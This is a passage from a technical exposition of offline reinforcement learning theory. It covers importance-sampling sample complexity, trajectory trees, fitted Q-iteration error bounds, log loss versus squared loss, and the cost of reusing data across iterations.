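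|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ Vmax · sqrt(A^H · ln(1/δ) / n).

A union bound over a finite policy class replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(|Π|/δ). The number of trajectories that suffices for choosing a policy is then, again up to a constant,

n = A^H · ln(|Π|/δ) / ε².

Apart from the factor A^H, this is the finite-class bound from supervised learning. With a single step the factor is only A, and companies use importance sampling for one-step problems such as recommendations.

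In an example with 20 steps, each logged action is chosen uniformly at random from two, and the policy π is deterministic. The ratio at each step is 2 if the logged action matches π's choice and 0 otherwise, so a trajectory gets the weight 2^20 = 1,048,576 if all 20 actions match and 0 otherwise. A log of a million trajectories contains on average 0.95 that match at every step. If every trajectory has a return of 10, the estimate is 0 with probability 39%, about 10.5 with probability 37%, and about 21 or more otherwise.

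Kearns and colleagues analysed a close variant that averages the returns of only the trajectories that agree with π. Their bound is 2^(H+3) · ln(2|Π|/δ)/ε² trajectories. With 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 3.1 billion for one policy and 14.7 billion for a million policies. This is less than five times as many, so the union bound again requires relatively little extra data. Nearly all of the data requirement comes from the horizon, and each further step doubles the number of trajectories.

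The weights stay small if π is close to the logging policy. When the log chooses between two actions with equal probability and π prefers one of them 52.5% of the time, the ratio is at most 1.05 per step and the weight at most 2.65 after 20 steps. For policies that differ more, the doubly robust estimator, among other refinements, reduces the variance of the observed rewards by subtracting a predicted value from them. According to Jiang, the variance is still exponential even with a perfect prediction, because the weights still multiply the randomness of the transitions.

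### Reusable trajectories

With a simulator that can restart from any state, the learner can use each piece of data to evaluate every policy. Kearns and colleagues do this by building a trajectory tree. The root is the starting state. The simulator tries each of two actions there, which gives two next states with their rewards, and repeats this at every new node down to depth H. Any deterministic policy follows a single path through the tree, and the rewards along that path give an unbiased estimate of its return over H steps. The same tree can therefore be used to evaluate many policies, just as the same labelled example can be used to evaluate many classifiers.

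The trees are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply, and about ln(|Π|/δ)/ε² trees suffice for a finite policy class. The exponential factor is now in the size of each tree, which has roughly 2^H nodes.

Infinite policy classes work as well. With two actions, a deterministic policy is a binary classifier of states, so a policy class has a VC dimension d. Two policies can get different returns on a tree only if they choose different actions at one of its nodes. The number of distinguishable policies on m trees is therefore at most the number of ways in which the class can label all the nodes, which is about (em·2^H/d)^d by the lemma of Sauer, Shelah and Perles. The logarithm of this number is proportional to H, and the number of trees needed is, up to a constant,

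m = (H·d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

Policies that apply a threshold to a linear function of ten features have d = 10. With 20 steps and the usual ε and δ, the bound is about 20,300 trees. Each tree takes about two million simulator calls, so the total is about 43 billion. These counts do not depend on the number of states, and the result holds even if the policy sees only part of the state. If the data come only from randomly chosen actions, without a simulator, the bound for infinite policy classes grows like 4^H instead of 2^H.

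In practice, the learner rarely needs whole trees. Kearns and colleagues point out that a local search can build only the paths taken by the policies it tries. Trying a thousand policies on the 20,300 trees takes at most 406 million simulator calls. Kearns and colleagues also mention work by Ng and Jordan that makes the dependence on H polynomial, using a stronger simulator that takes its random numbers as an input. The learner can then test every policy on the same list of random numbers. Proofs of this kind must also limit the simulator's complexity.

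### Whether the exponential cost is necessary

Jiang and Xie give a simple process on which importance sampling fails. It has one state and two actions, and the logging policy chooses between the actions at random. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each trajectory has 20 steps. A hundred trajectories contain about 1,000 uses of each action, so the average reward of each action can be estimated with a standard error of at most 0.016. The return of the policy that always takes the first action is 20 times that action's average reward, so its standard error is at most 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 20. The returns of other policies combine the same two averages in different proportions. With the same hundred trajectories, importance sampling estimates the return of always taking the first action as 0 with probability 99.99%.

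The exponential cost is not inherent in the problem. It comes from importance sampling, which treats the 2^20 possible action sequences as separate experiments, although they all pass through the same state. Under the Markov assumption, an observation from one trajectory is equally valid for any other that reaches the same state.

If trajectories never meet in a common state, this kind of sharing is impossible. Imagine a tree with a different state at every node and a reward at only one of its 2^H leaves. Each run checks one leaf, so a learner with no other information needs on the order of 2^H runs to find it. A lower bound that Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved in 2016 makes this precise. As Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, reports it, there are policy classes for which any method needs at least on the order of

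min(A^H, |Π|, |S|·A) / ε²

samples, even with a simulator, where A is now the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Known methods nearly achieve each of the three terms: importance sampling the first, running every policy the second, and algorithms for small state spaces the third.

Some policy classes need much less data than this worst case. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, measure a policy class by its spanning capacity, the largest number of state-action pairs, over all deterministic processes, that its policies can together reach at a single step. With a simulator, the spanning capacity determines the sample complexity up to factors of ln|Π| and powers of H.

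If each policy chooses action 1 in one particular state and action 0 everywhere else, its trajectories contain action 1 at most once, so the log only has to cover sequences with at most one such action. About H³·ln(1/δ)/ε² trajectories are then enough. When H = 20, the factor H³ is 8,000, compared with a million before. Without a simulator, though, a small spanning capacity is not always enough. Jia and colleagues construct a policy class whose data requirement grows faster than any polynomial in its spanning capacity.

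Li also shows that a simple process does not necessarily help a learner that knows only a policy class. In his example, some data distribution covers every policy well, but any learner of this kind still needs exponentially many simulator calls. Value-based methods with a suitable function class can learn efficiently when such a distribution exists.

### Small state spaces

With few states, the learner can use the shared structure without choosing a function class. Yin, Bai and Wang (2020), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, count the transitions in the log, estimate the transition probabilities and rewards at each step, and compute every policy's return in the estimated process. Their bounds depend on d_m, the smallest probability with which the logging policy visits any reachable state-action pair at a given step. Rescaled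 so that ε is a fraction of the maximum return, and without constants and logarithms, the numbers of trajectories are:

| Policies evaluated at once | Trajectories |
|---|---|
| One policy fixed in advance | 1/(d_m ε²) |
| All deterministic policies | H·\|S\|/(d_m ε²) |
| All policies, including random ones | H²·\|S\|/(d_m ε²) |
| Policies close to the best one in the estimated process | H/(d_m ε²) |
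| Lower bound for all deterministic policies | H/(d_m ε²) |

The second row follows from the first by a union bound. A deterministic policy may choose differently at each step, so there are A^(H·|S|) such policies, and the logarithm of this number is H·|S|·ln A. The fourth row is enough for learning because any accurate planning method applied to the estimated process returns one of these policies. It also matches the lower bound, so a uniform convergence argument gives the best possible rate here.

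If the machine from the first section starts in good condition and the operator runs or repairs it at random, d_m is 1/8. At 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the fourth row then gives 16,000 trajectories, while the importance sampling formula, 2^20/ε², gives 105 million.

Still, d_m is at most 1/(|S|·A), so the number of states has come back into the bound.

Evaluating all policies at once also requires a log that covers every reachable state-action pair, whereas finding a good policy requires covering only the pairs that one optimal policy visits, as Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) note in their review, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*. If nobody ever ran a worn machine, the log can still support the policy of repairing worn ones, but it cannot be used to estimate how much running them would have earned.

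### What value functions change

In large state spaces, methods like FQI still benefit from shared states by learning a Q-function from a function class F. The data then need to cover the state-action pairs that policies visit, not whole sequences of actions. In the one-state process, a policy that always takes the first action is at most twice as likely as the log to produce any state-action pair, at any horizon. The concentrability coefficient C is therefore 2, while the importance weight grows to 2^H.

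Importance sampling and FQI can be compared on the same class F, because the greedy policies of F form a policy class no larger than F. Importance sampling over these policies needs about A^H·ln|F|/ε² trajectories. In Chen and Jiang's bound for FQI, the factor C/(1−γ)⁴ takes the place of A^H. With γ = 0.95 and C = 2, this factor is 320,000. For the same γ, importance sampling needs trajectories of 45 steps to leave out less than a tenth of Vmax, and with two actions A^H is then 2^45, or about 35 trillion.

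Unlike importance sampling, FQI needs assumptions about a function class to estimate the return. Importance sampling finds nearly the best policy in Π even if Π contains no good policy, while FQI's guarantee requires completeness. Li adds that the best policy can be simple even when Q* is very complicated, as when a short rule for acting has consequences that are hard to predict.

Recent work still needs assumptions, but weaker ones. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) assumes that every policy's Q-function is linear in d known features. If the log consists of complete trajectories and has concentrability coefficient C, about C⁵H⁷d³/ε² trajectories are enough to evaluate a policy to within ε over a horizon of H steps. For 20 steps, H⁷ alone is 1.28 billion, so this bound improves on importance sampling only for longer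 horizons.

Testing a policy is also harder than testing a classifier. A classifier's error rate on held-out examples is a reliable estimate of its true error rate, however the classifier was trained. The equivalent test for a policy is importance sampling on held-out trajectories, which is impractical over long horizons. The alternative is fitted Q-evaluation, a version of FQI that estimates the Q-function of a fixed policy. It replaces the maximum in the label with the value of the action that the policy would take, and it needs its own assumption about F. Jiang argues that this leaves offline reinforcement learning without the simple validation step of supervised learning. Even picking Q* out of two candidate functions with a modest held-out set is nontrivial, because label noise can make the wrong one look better.

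## One round of fitted Q-iteration as a regression problem

In round k, FQI fits a function to the labels y = r + γ · max over a' of g(s',a'), where g is the previous estimate f_{k−1}. We assume for now that g does not depend on the tuples, which holds in the first round but can fail in later rounds because they reuse the data. Each round is then an ordinary regression with independent examples, and uniform convergence over F bounds its error. Analyzing the squared loss more closely gives a much tighter bound.

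### What the regression estimates

With g fixed, the label is Tg(s,a) plus noise with mean zero. Expanding the square gives, for any f,

E(f(s,a) − y)² = E(f(s,a) − Tg(s,a))² + E(Tg(s,a) − y)².

The cross term averages to zero at every state-action pair, because f and Tg are constants there and the noise has mean zero. The last term does not involve f, so Tg is the best possible predictor of the label. Writing ‖h‖_μ for the root mean square of a function h under the data distribution μ, the excess risk of f is

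L(f) − L(Tg) = ‖f − Tg‖²_μ.

In the machine example with g = f₁, the labels for running a good machine have noise variance 0.0306. A function that predicts 1.4 there instead of the mean, 1.325, has excess risk 0.075², or 0.0056. If F contains Tg, as Bellman completeness ensures, sampling error is the only error in the round.

### From the sample to the data distribution

Munos and Szepesvári bounded the error of a single round of fitted value iteration. The learner starts with the previous estimate V of the state values, draws N states from μ, and simulates every action M times in each state. For each sampled state s, it averages r + γV(s') over the M simulations of each action and uses the largest average as the label V̂(s). The target TV(s) is the largest expected value of r + γV(s') over the actions.

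Let V' be the function in F that fits the labels best, f* the function in F closest to TV, and ‖·‖_N the root mean square over the N sampled states. Their proof connects V' to TV in five steps, which all hold together with probability at least 1−δ:

1. ‖V' − TV‖_μ ≤ ‖V' − TV‖_N + ε/4, because N is large.
2. ‖V' − TV‖_N ≤ ‖V' − V̂‖_N + ε/4, because M is large and the labels are close to TV.
3. ‖V' − V̂‖_N ≤ ‖f* − V̂‖_N, because V' is the best fit to the labels.
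4. ‖f* − V̂‖_N ≤ ‖f* − TV‖_N + ε/4, again because M is large.
5. ‖f* − TV‖_N ≤ ‖f* − TV‖_μ + ε/4, again because N is large.

Together, the steps give ‖V' − TV‖_μ ≤ ‖f* − TV‖_μ + ε. Steps 1, 3 and 5 are the two-line argument for ERM, and steps 2 and 4 switch between the labels and their target. Because V' depends on the sample, step 1 needs uniform convergence, which Pollard's inequality provides. Steps 2 and 4 need only Hoeffding's inequality for each sampled state and action, plus a union bound over all of them.

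The constants are very large. For the machine, whose value function consists of two numbers, an error of a tenth of Vmax with δ = 0.05 requires about 210 billion sampled states and 25,000 simulations of each action in each state.

### The bias of a sampled maximum

M has to be large to limit the upward bias of the labels in fitted value iteration. Suppose two actions each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and the episode then ends, so the state's value is 0.5. With one simulation per action (M = 1), the higher of the two outcomes is 1 with probability 3/4, so the average label is 0.75. Drawing more states doesn't reduce this bias.

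With 100 simulations per action, the bias in this example falls to about 0.028. The bias shrinks like 1/√M, so keeping it below ε requires M proportional to 1/ε². When the fit minimizes p-th powers of the errors, N grows like ε^(−2p), so the total N·M grows like ε^(−(2p+2)). An ordinary regression needs only M = 1, so its total grows like ε^(−2p). For squared error (p = 2), reducing ε tenfold therefore multiplies the data by a million in fitted Q-iteration and by ten thousand in ordinary regression.

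Learning Q-functions removes this bias because T then takes the expectation of a maximum, whereas for state values it takes the maximum of several expectations. The maximum in FQI's label is over the values of a known function g at one observed next state, so there is no expectation inside it to estimate, and a single next state gives an unbiased label. In the example, each action has its own labels, and they average 0.5 for both actions.

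Some optimism remains when g is a noisy estimate, because its maximum at s' tends to be too high. In the analysis, this is an error of the round that produced g, and the current round's labels still have mean exactly Tg.

Steps 2 and 4 of the five-step proof fail for FQI because each tuple has only one next state, so the labels stay far from Tg no matter how much data there is. Comparing the losses of f and Tg on the same tuples fixes this, because most of the noise cancels.

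### The fast rate

For each f in F, define the excess loss on one tuple as

X_f = (f(s,a) − y)² − (Tg(s,a) − y)² = (f(s,a) − Tg(s,a)) · (f(s,a) + Tg(s,a) − 2y).

Its mean is ‖f − Tg‖²_μ, by the identity above. Since f, Tg and y all lie between 0 and Vmax, the last factor lies between −2Vmax and 2Vmax. Squaring gives

Var(X_f) ≤ E[X_f²] ≤ 4Vmax² · ‖f − Tg‖²_μ = 4Vmax² · E[X_f].

The closer f is to Tg, the less its excess loss fluctuates. For a good machine that runs, predicting 1.4 gives an excess loss of −0.021 or +0.032, depending on the label. Predicting 1.35, which is a third as far from Tg, gives −0.008 or +0.009, so the spread is also a third as large.

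Bernstein's inequality makes use of this. If n independent values have variance σ² and never fall more than b below their mean, then with probability at least 1−δ their average falls short of the mean by at most

sqrt(2σ² · ln(1/δ)/n) + 2b · ln(1/δ)/(3n).

Hoeffding's inequality has the range of the values where this has σ. Here b is at most 2Vmax². A union bound over F replaces 1/δ with |F|/δ. With the abbreviation u = Vmax² · ln(|F|/δ)/n, every f in F then satisfies

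E[X_f] − (average of X_f over the tuples) ≤ sqrt(8u · E[X_f]) + 4u/3.

The fitted function f_k has the smallest squared error on the data of any function in F, and Tg is in F, so the average excess loss of f_k is at most 0. Let e = ‖f_k − Tg‖²_μ. Then

e ≤ sqrt(8ue) + 4u/3 ≤ e/2 + 4u + 4u/3,

because the geometric mean of e and 8u is at most their arithmetic mean. Solving for e gives

‖f_k − Tg‖²_μ ≤ (32/3) · Vmax² · ln(|F|/δ)/n.

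Chen and Jiang prove a version with the constant 56/3 that also allows Tg to lie slightly outside the class. The argument remains standard. For example, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses the same steps to bound the error of a reward function fitted by least squares.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the same squared error only by Vmax² · sqrt(2·ln(2|F|/δ)/n). For a million functions and δ = 0.05, the numbers of tuples that suffice are:

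| Root-mean-square error, as a fraction of Vmax | With Hoeffding | With Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21,900 | 4,500 |
| 0.1 | 350,000 | 17,900 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 billion | 1.8 million |

The policy's loss depends on the root-mean-square error, so it shrinks like n^(−1/2) with the fast rate but only like n^(−1/4) with the slow one. Chen and Jiang point out that earlier analyses, including the one by Munos and Szepesvári, contain a slow term that dominates for large n. Chen and Jiang's own bound has such a term only when Tg can lie outside F, and the term never dominates because it is the geometric mean of the fast term and the approximation error.

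### Infinite classes

For an infinite class, Rademacher complexity again gives only the slow rate, because the functions that best match the random signs may be far from Tg, and the regression is very unlikely to return them. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Jin and Li, 2021) instead uses local Rademacher complexity, a tool from supervised learning that includes only functions whose squared distance from the best fit in F is at most r.

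For linear functions of d features, we can choose coordinates in which the features are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1 under μ. If a function is at squared distance r from the best fit, their weight vectors are then √r apart. The calculation for weight vectors of bounded length gives a local complexity of at most √(rd/n).

Applying this bound repeatedly can tighten it. If the squared error is at most r, then up to constants it is also at most sqrt(rd/n), which may be smaller and can then be used as the new r. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, an initial bound of 1 becomes 0.032, then 0.0056, then 0.0024, and converges to 0.001. This limit is d/n, the fixed point where r = sqrt(rd/n). It is called the critical radius, and it replaces ln(|F|)/n in the finite-class bound.

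Duan and colleagues work with episodes of H steps, a separate regression for each step and n tuples per regression. They bound the squared error of FQI, averaged over the steps, by a constant times

H · (sum of the H critical radii) + H² · ln(H/δ)/n,

plus terms for targets outside the class. Their critical radius for linear functions is at most 2d/n, compared with a Rademacher complexity of H·sqrt(2d/n) for the whole class. For linear functions that use only s out of d features, it is proportional to s·ln(d)/n if the features are Gaussian, with a factor that grows when they are strongly correlated. Ten features out of a million then count as about 138 (10 × ln 1,000,000), not as a million. For kernel methods the critical radius depends on how quickly the eigenvalues of the kernel decay under the data distribution, so an infinite-dimensional class can still have a small one.

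### Squared loss or log loss

Squared loss is not the only loss whose best predictor is the mean. The log loss, familiar from classification, is

y · ln(1/f) + (1−y) · ln(1/(1−f))

for labels and predictions between 0 and 1, and its expected value is also smallest when f is the mean of y. Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, run FQI with log loss and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. They state the problem in terms of costs, scaled so that the total discounted cost of a trajectory lies between 0 and 1, and the label contains a minimum instead of a maximum.

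Their assumptions are those of Chen and Jiang's theorem. Let b = sqrt(C·ln(|F|/δ)/n)/(1−γ)², which is the bound for squared loss up to constants and logarithmic factors, and let v* be the expected cost of the optimal policy. After enough rounds, the bound for log loss is, again up to such factors,

√v* · b + b².

If b is 0.1 and the optimal policy always reaches its goal at no cost (v* = 0), the bound drops from 0.1 to 0.01. With v* = 0.01 it is 0.02, and with v* near 1 it does not improve. Results of this kind are called small-cost or first-order bounds.

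The gain comes from how log loss trades off errors at different inputs when the function class F is restricted. If F contained every function, minimizing either loss would give the average label at each input, but with a restricted F, some errors have to be larger so that others can be smaller. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean m has variance at most m(1−m), so labels with a mean near 0 or 1 have low variance. Near the minimum, the expected log loss exceeds its smallest value by about (f−m)²/(2m(1−m)), which is the squared error divided by twice this maximum variance. Squared loss penalizes predicting 0.11 when the mean is 0.01 and predicting 0.6 when the mean is 0.5 equally, but the first error adds 0.081 to the expected log loss and the second adds only 0.020.

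Dylan Foster and Akshay Krishnamurthy showed in 2021 that least squares really does miss this gain in one-step decision problems. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, give a simplified version of their example. For n = 10,000 examples, each of which shows the costs of both actions, it looks like this:

| | Common state | Rare state (probability 1/10,000) |
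|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | costs 1 with probability 1/80,000, otherwise 0 | costs 0 or 1 with equal probability |
| Action 2 | always costs 1/800 | always costs 1/2 |

The class F contains the true expected costs and one wrong function that predicts 1/400 for action 1 in the common state and 0 for it in the rare state. With probability about 16%, the rare state occurs exactly once among the 10,000 examples and action 1 costs 0 in all of them. The true function then has a total squared error of 0.25, nearly all of it from the single rare example, and the wrong function has 0.06. Least squares therefore returns the wrong function, whose greedy policy takes action 2 in the common state, where its expected cost is a hundred times that of action 1. With log loss, the totals are 0.8 for the true function and 25 for the wrong one, so the same data lead to the right policy. For general n, the optimal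 cost in this example is at most 1/n, yet with probability at least 0.1 the least-squares policy loses at least 1/(32√n).

This is consistent with the fast rate, because that rate concerns the mean squared error, while a policy's loss depends more directly on the mean absolute error. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction precise. The mean absolute error is never larger than the root-mean-square error, and it can be much smaller when the errors are concentrated on rare inputs. The paper constructs a problem where log loss has a mean absolute error of order 1/n, although its root-mean-square error is 1/(2√n) with probability at least 18%. On a similar problem, the mean absolute error of least squares is at least 1/(3√n) with the same probability. The paper's bound is for rewards and shrinks when the best policy earns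 close to the maximum.

Log loss can converge slowly even on easy problems. Wang and colleagues construct a case in which the best action has a fixed cost of 1/2, and so zero variance, but log loss still converges only at the rate 1/√n. Fitting the whole distribution of costs by maximum likelihood gives a bound that scales with the variance, but the class must contain the true distribution, not just its mean. *Second-Order Bounds for [0,1]-Valued Regression via Betting Loss* (2025) looks for a variance-dependent bound in ordinary regression using a different loss function.

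The experiments mostly agree with the theory. In the 2024 paper, Ayoub and colleagues ran FQI with log loss and with squared loss on the same random driving data from the car-on-a-hill task, with a cost of 1 for failing to reach the top within 800 steps. With log loss, FQI learned a nearly optimal policy from data that contained a single successful trajectory, and it needed fewer samples than with squared loss whether the data held 1, 5 or 30 successes. Part of the gap may have come from the optimizer. The predictions passed through a sigmoid, which makes the squared loss non-convex, so the optimizer was not guaranteed to find the minimum.

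The 2025 experiments avoid this problem by solving the least-squares regressions exactly. The task was to balance a pole, for which a perfect policy exists. With a small set of features, log loss led to fewer failures than squared loss. With a larger set, the two performed similarly, although learning was still fastest with log loss. This fits the explanation that the choice of loss matters most when the function class is restrictive.

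For deep networks the evidence is mixed. On the Atari game Seaquest, DQN with log loss beat DQN with squared loss and matched C51, a more complex method that learns the distribution of returns. On Asterix the two versions of DQN scored about the same, and both did worse than C51.

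## Regression targets built from the same data

The single-round bound assumes that the previous estimate g does not depend on the tuples. If FQI reuses its data, this assumption fails from the second round on. One way to repair the proof is to use new data in every round. Another, which needs far less data, is to prove the single-round bound for all possible g at once.

### Where the single-round proof fails

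With g fixed, the excess loss X_f of a tuple depends only on that tuple. The n values are then independent, as Bernstein's inequality requires, and have mean ‖f − Tg‖²_μ. If g = f_{k−1}, each value depends on all n tuples, because g was computed from all of them. The values are then no longer independent, and conditional on g, the labels no longer have mean Tg.

The machine example shows the effect in round three. (Its rewards are not random, so f₁ is the same for every log that contains all four state-action pairs.) Suppose the log contains four runs of a good machine, three of which left it good. Round two then gives f₂(good, run) = 1.4125, and the Bellman operator gives

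Tf₂(good, run) = 1 + 0.5 × (½ × 1.4125 + ½ × 0.5) = 1.478.

Labels from four new runs would have this expected average. The labels from the four old runs average 1 + 0.5 × (¾ × 1.4125 + ¼ × 0.5) = 1.592. The lucky outcomes in the old runs raise the value of a good machine in round two, then give that value too much weight in round three.

Averaged over all possible outcomes of the four runs, f₃(good, run) is 1.467 with reused data and 1.456 with fresh data. This bias of 0.011 is small compared with the random error of a single log, which is about 0.125. The bias also shrinks faster than the random error as the log grows.

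A rich function class could lead to much larger errors. Suppose all rewards are zero, the next states are spread over a huge state space, and F contains a million functions that assign each state a value of 0 or Vmax by coin flips. For a g chosen in advance, the labels average about γVmax/2. With 20 tuples, however, about one function in F is expected to have the value Vmax at all 20 next states. If the data led FQI to that function in round k−1, every label in round k would be γVmax, twice the correct average. FQI chooses f_{k−1} to fit the previous round's labels, not to find such a function, but the single-round proof does not rule out that it picks one.

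Only the concentration step of the proof needs to change. The rest holds for any g, however FQI computed it. The variance of X_f is still at most 4Vmax² times its mean for each fixed pair of functions, f_k still has the smallest squared error on the data, and Tg is still in F by completeness.

### Fresh data in every round

If round k uses tuples that played no part in computing f_{k−1}, the earlier proof needs only one extra step, which Munos and Szepesvári give for fitted value iteration. For each fixed g, the round-k regression with targets built from g exceeds its error bound with probability at most δ/K. Because the new tuples are independent of f_{k−1}, the same holds conditional on f_{k−1}, and averaging over f_{k−1} keeps the failure probability at most δ/K. By the union bound, all K regressions meet their error bounds with probability at least 1−δ.

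A learner with a simulator can draw a new batch for every round, while a learner with a fixed log has to split it into K parts, one per round. Chen and Jiang point out that the neural network analysis by Fan and colleagues uses fresh data in each round and so avoids the difficulty of reusing data.

Splitting the data can increase the overall error, even in the machine example. With eight logged runs of a good machine, f₃(good, run) has a root-mean-square error of 0.089 when rounds two and three both use all eight runs. Using four runs in round two and the other four in round three removes the bias but raises the error to 0.106.

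### One bound for all pairs of functions

ERM uses the data to choose f, which is why the supervised bound has to hold for every f in F. FQI also uses the data to choose g, so the bound has to hold for every g as well. For each pair (f, g), define

X_{f,g} = (f(s,a) − y_g)² − (Tg(s,a) − y_g)², where y_g = r + γ · max over a' of g(s',a').

Both functions are fixed here, so Bernstein's inequality applies as before. There are |F|² pairs, and the union bound replaces ln(|F|/δ) with ln(|F|²/δ). With probability at least 1−δ, the inequality then holds for all pairs at once, including the pair (f_k, f_{k−1}) that FQI happens to produce. The remaining steps of the single-round proof give, for every round k,

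‖f_k − Tf_{k−1}‖²_μ ≤ (32/3) · Vmax² · ln(|F|²/δ)/n.

The uniform convergence bound does not depend on the number of rounds, so Chen and Jiang can let that number go to infinity in their theorem, which assumes one reused data set. The estimates need not converge, since they all belong to F.

Because ln(|F|²/δ) is less than twice ln(|F|/δ), reusing the data in every round requires at most twice as many tuples as a single round. The table is for a million functions and δ = 0.05, and its last column gives the number of tuples that keeps the root-mean-square error of every round below a tenth of Vmax. By the bound of Ernst and colleagues, 57 rounds are enough to bring the loss from stopping early below 5% of Vmax when γ = 0.9. The figure of 757 rounds, given earlier, is for γ = 0.99 and a loss of 10%.

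| Data | Rounds | Logarithmic factor, summed over batches | Tuples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch, g fixed in advance | 1 | 16.8 | 17,900 |
| One batch, reused | any number | 30.6 | 32,700 |
| Fresh batch for each round | 57 | 1,190 | 1.27 million |
| Fresh batch for each round | 757 | 17,700 | 18.9 million |

For 57 rounds, the fresh batches need 57 × ln(57 × 10⁶/0.05), or about 39 times as much data as reuse. For 757 rounds the ratio is about 580. These ratios overstate the gap a little, because every later round shrinks an earlier error by a factor of γ, so early rounds need less data. For γ = 0.9 and the same final error, the best allocation of data across rounds cuts the total by nearly half, but fresh batches still need about 20 times as much data as reuse.

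Some published bounds, such as the one in the FQI analysis of *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), contain ln(K/δ) and a single capacity term. A union bound over the K rounds gives this form when each round's target is fixed before its data arrive. A union bound over pairs of functions has a second capacity term in place of ln K.

The argument over pairs, as given here, assumes a single data set of independent tuples. Haußmann and colleagues use it only for that case, in a proposition separate from their main theorems, which require each tuple to be used in exactly one regression. Their theory does not cover replay memories or other schemes in which a learner keeps collecting data and reuses stored tuples in later regressions. Many deep reinforcement learning methods work this way, including the continuous-action algorithms soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3.

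### Infinite classes

When F is infinite, covering numbers replace |F|, and the proof needs a cover of the pairs (f, g). Munos and Szepesvári consider the class of all differences f − Tg. If N₁ functions cover F at resolution r/2 and N₂ functions cover the set of all Tg at resolution r/2, then the N₁·N₂ differences between them cover the whole class at resolution r, so the logarithm of its covering number is at most log N₁ + log N₂.

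The Bellman operator T satisfies the contraction property ‖Tg − Th‖∞ ≤ γ‖g − h‖∞. So if a set of functions covers F at resolution r in the maximum norm, applying T to each of them gives a set that covers the Bellman images Tg of all g in F at resolution γr. Covering the Bellman images at a given resolution in this norm therefore takes no more functions than covering F.

For example, consider linear functions of ten features, with weight vectors no longer than Vmax and feature vectors no longer than 1. Two such functions differ by at most the distance between their weight vectors, so a cover of the ten-dimensional ball of weight vectors also gives a cover of the functions. A standard volume argument shows that this takes at most (1 + 2Vmax/r)¹⁰ points. At r = Vmax/10, the logarithm is 30 for F alone. With γ = 0.9, it is 73 for the differences f − Tg, of which 37 comes from f and 36 from Tg.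 Reusing the data thus makes the capacity term about 2.4 times as large, whereas with 57 fresh batches the term of 30 would apply to each batch.

The maximum norm is necessary here because Tg(s,a) depends on g at next states that the sample may not contain, so two functions can agree at every sampled point and still have very different images under T. But this norm is too strict for some useful classes. Any two different threshold functions on the real line are at distance 1 in it, so the class of threshold functions has an infinite covering number, although its pseudo-dimension is 1. Regression trees, which Ernst and colleagues used for FQI, have the same problem when they can split anywhere.

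*Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) uses both approaches to analyze a version of FQI that maximizes the long-run average reward without discounting. For independent tuples, it takes a union bound over pairs from two max-norm covers. Without a discount factor, the estimates can grow by the maximum reward in every round, so each round has a larger function class than the last. The union bound therefore also covers the K rounds, which adds only ln K to the logarithm.

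The analysis for data from a single trajectory uses pseudo-dimension. The squared error on a tuple depends on f and g only through the value of f at the logged pair (s,a) and the maximum of g over actions at the logged next state s'. If two pairs of functions nearly agree on these values, their losses are also close. This approach requires a bound on the capacity of the class of maxima, which contains the function s ↦ max over a of g(s,a) for every g in F, but it does not require a cover of the images Tg.

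The maximum is at least t exactly when g(s,a) ≥ t for at least one action. The region below the graph of the maximum is therefore a union of |A| regions, one per action, where |A| is the number of actions. Each region comes from a class whose VC dimension is at most the pseudo-dimension V of F, so by the lemma of Sauer, Shelah and Perles it can label m points in at most (em/V)^V ways. The union can then label them in at most (em/V)^(V|A|) ways, and shattering requires 2^m. Solving for m, as Blumer and colleagues did for general unions in 1989, shows that the pseudo-dimension of the maxima is at most

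2 · |A| · V · log₂(3|A|).

This bound can be far too high. For the machine, with V = 5 and two actions, it gives about 52, but the maxima are functions on only two states and have pseudo-dimension 2.

Counting covers directly gives a better result. At any state, two maxima differ by at most the sum of the differences over all actions. Take the n next states, pair each with every action, and cover F on these n|A| points at resolution r/|A|. The maxima of the covering functions then cover all the maxima at resolution r. Haussler's bound applies to any set of points, so the number of actions adds only V·ln|A| to the logarithm. The table gives the logarithm of the covering number for ten linear features (V = 11) at a tenth of the value range:

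| Class | Two actions | Ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| F itself | 47 | 47 |
| Maxima, covered directly | 55 | 73 |
| Maxima, through their pseudo-dimension | 460 | 4,300 |

With the direct count, the maximum over actions adds little to the capacity term, and the total for a pair is between two and three times the total for a single regression.

### Reuse in fitted value iteration

In 2008, Munos and Szepesvári compared fresh and reused data for fitted value iteration, where reuse adds a requirement. With reused data, the same M simulations of an action must give accurate averages for every V in F at once, not just for one fixed V, so M must also grow with the capacity of F.

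For a total budget of n samples and squared-error fits, their bounds on the sampling error are, without constants and logarithms:

- fresh data: (K·V_F/n)^(1/6)
- reused data: (V_D·V_F/n)^(1/6)

Here V_F is the pseudo-dimension of F, and V_D is the pseudo-dimension of the differences f − Tg. Reusing the data gives a smaller bound when the number of rounds K exceeds V_D. The best K is about 1/ln(1/γ), which is close to the effective horizon. If V_D is 11, fresh data give a slightly smaller bound at γ = 0.9, where K is about 9.5. At γ = 0.99, where K is about 100, reuse achieves the same bound with a ninth of the data.

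FQI has no such threshold. The capacities of F and its targets add instead of multiplying, because there is no separate M to enlarge. Under the finite-class bounds, reusing one dataset for all K iterations takes less data than drawing a fresh batch for each whenever K ≥ 2.

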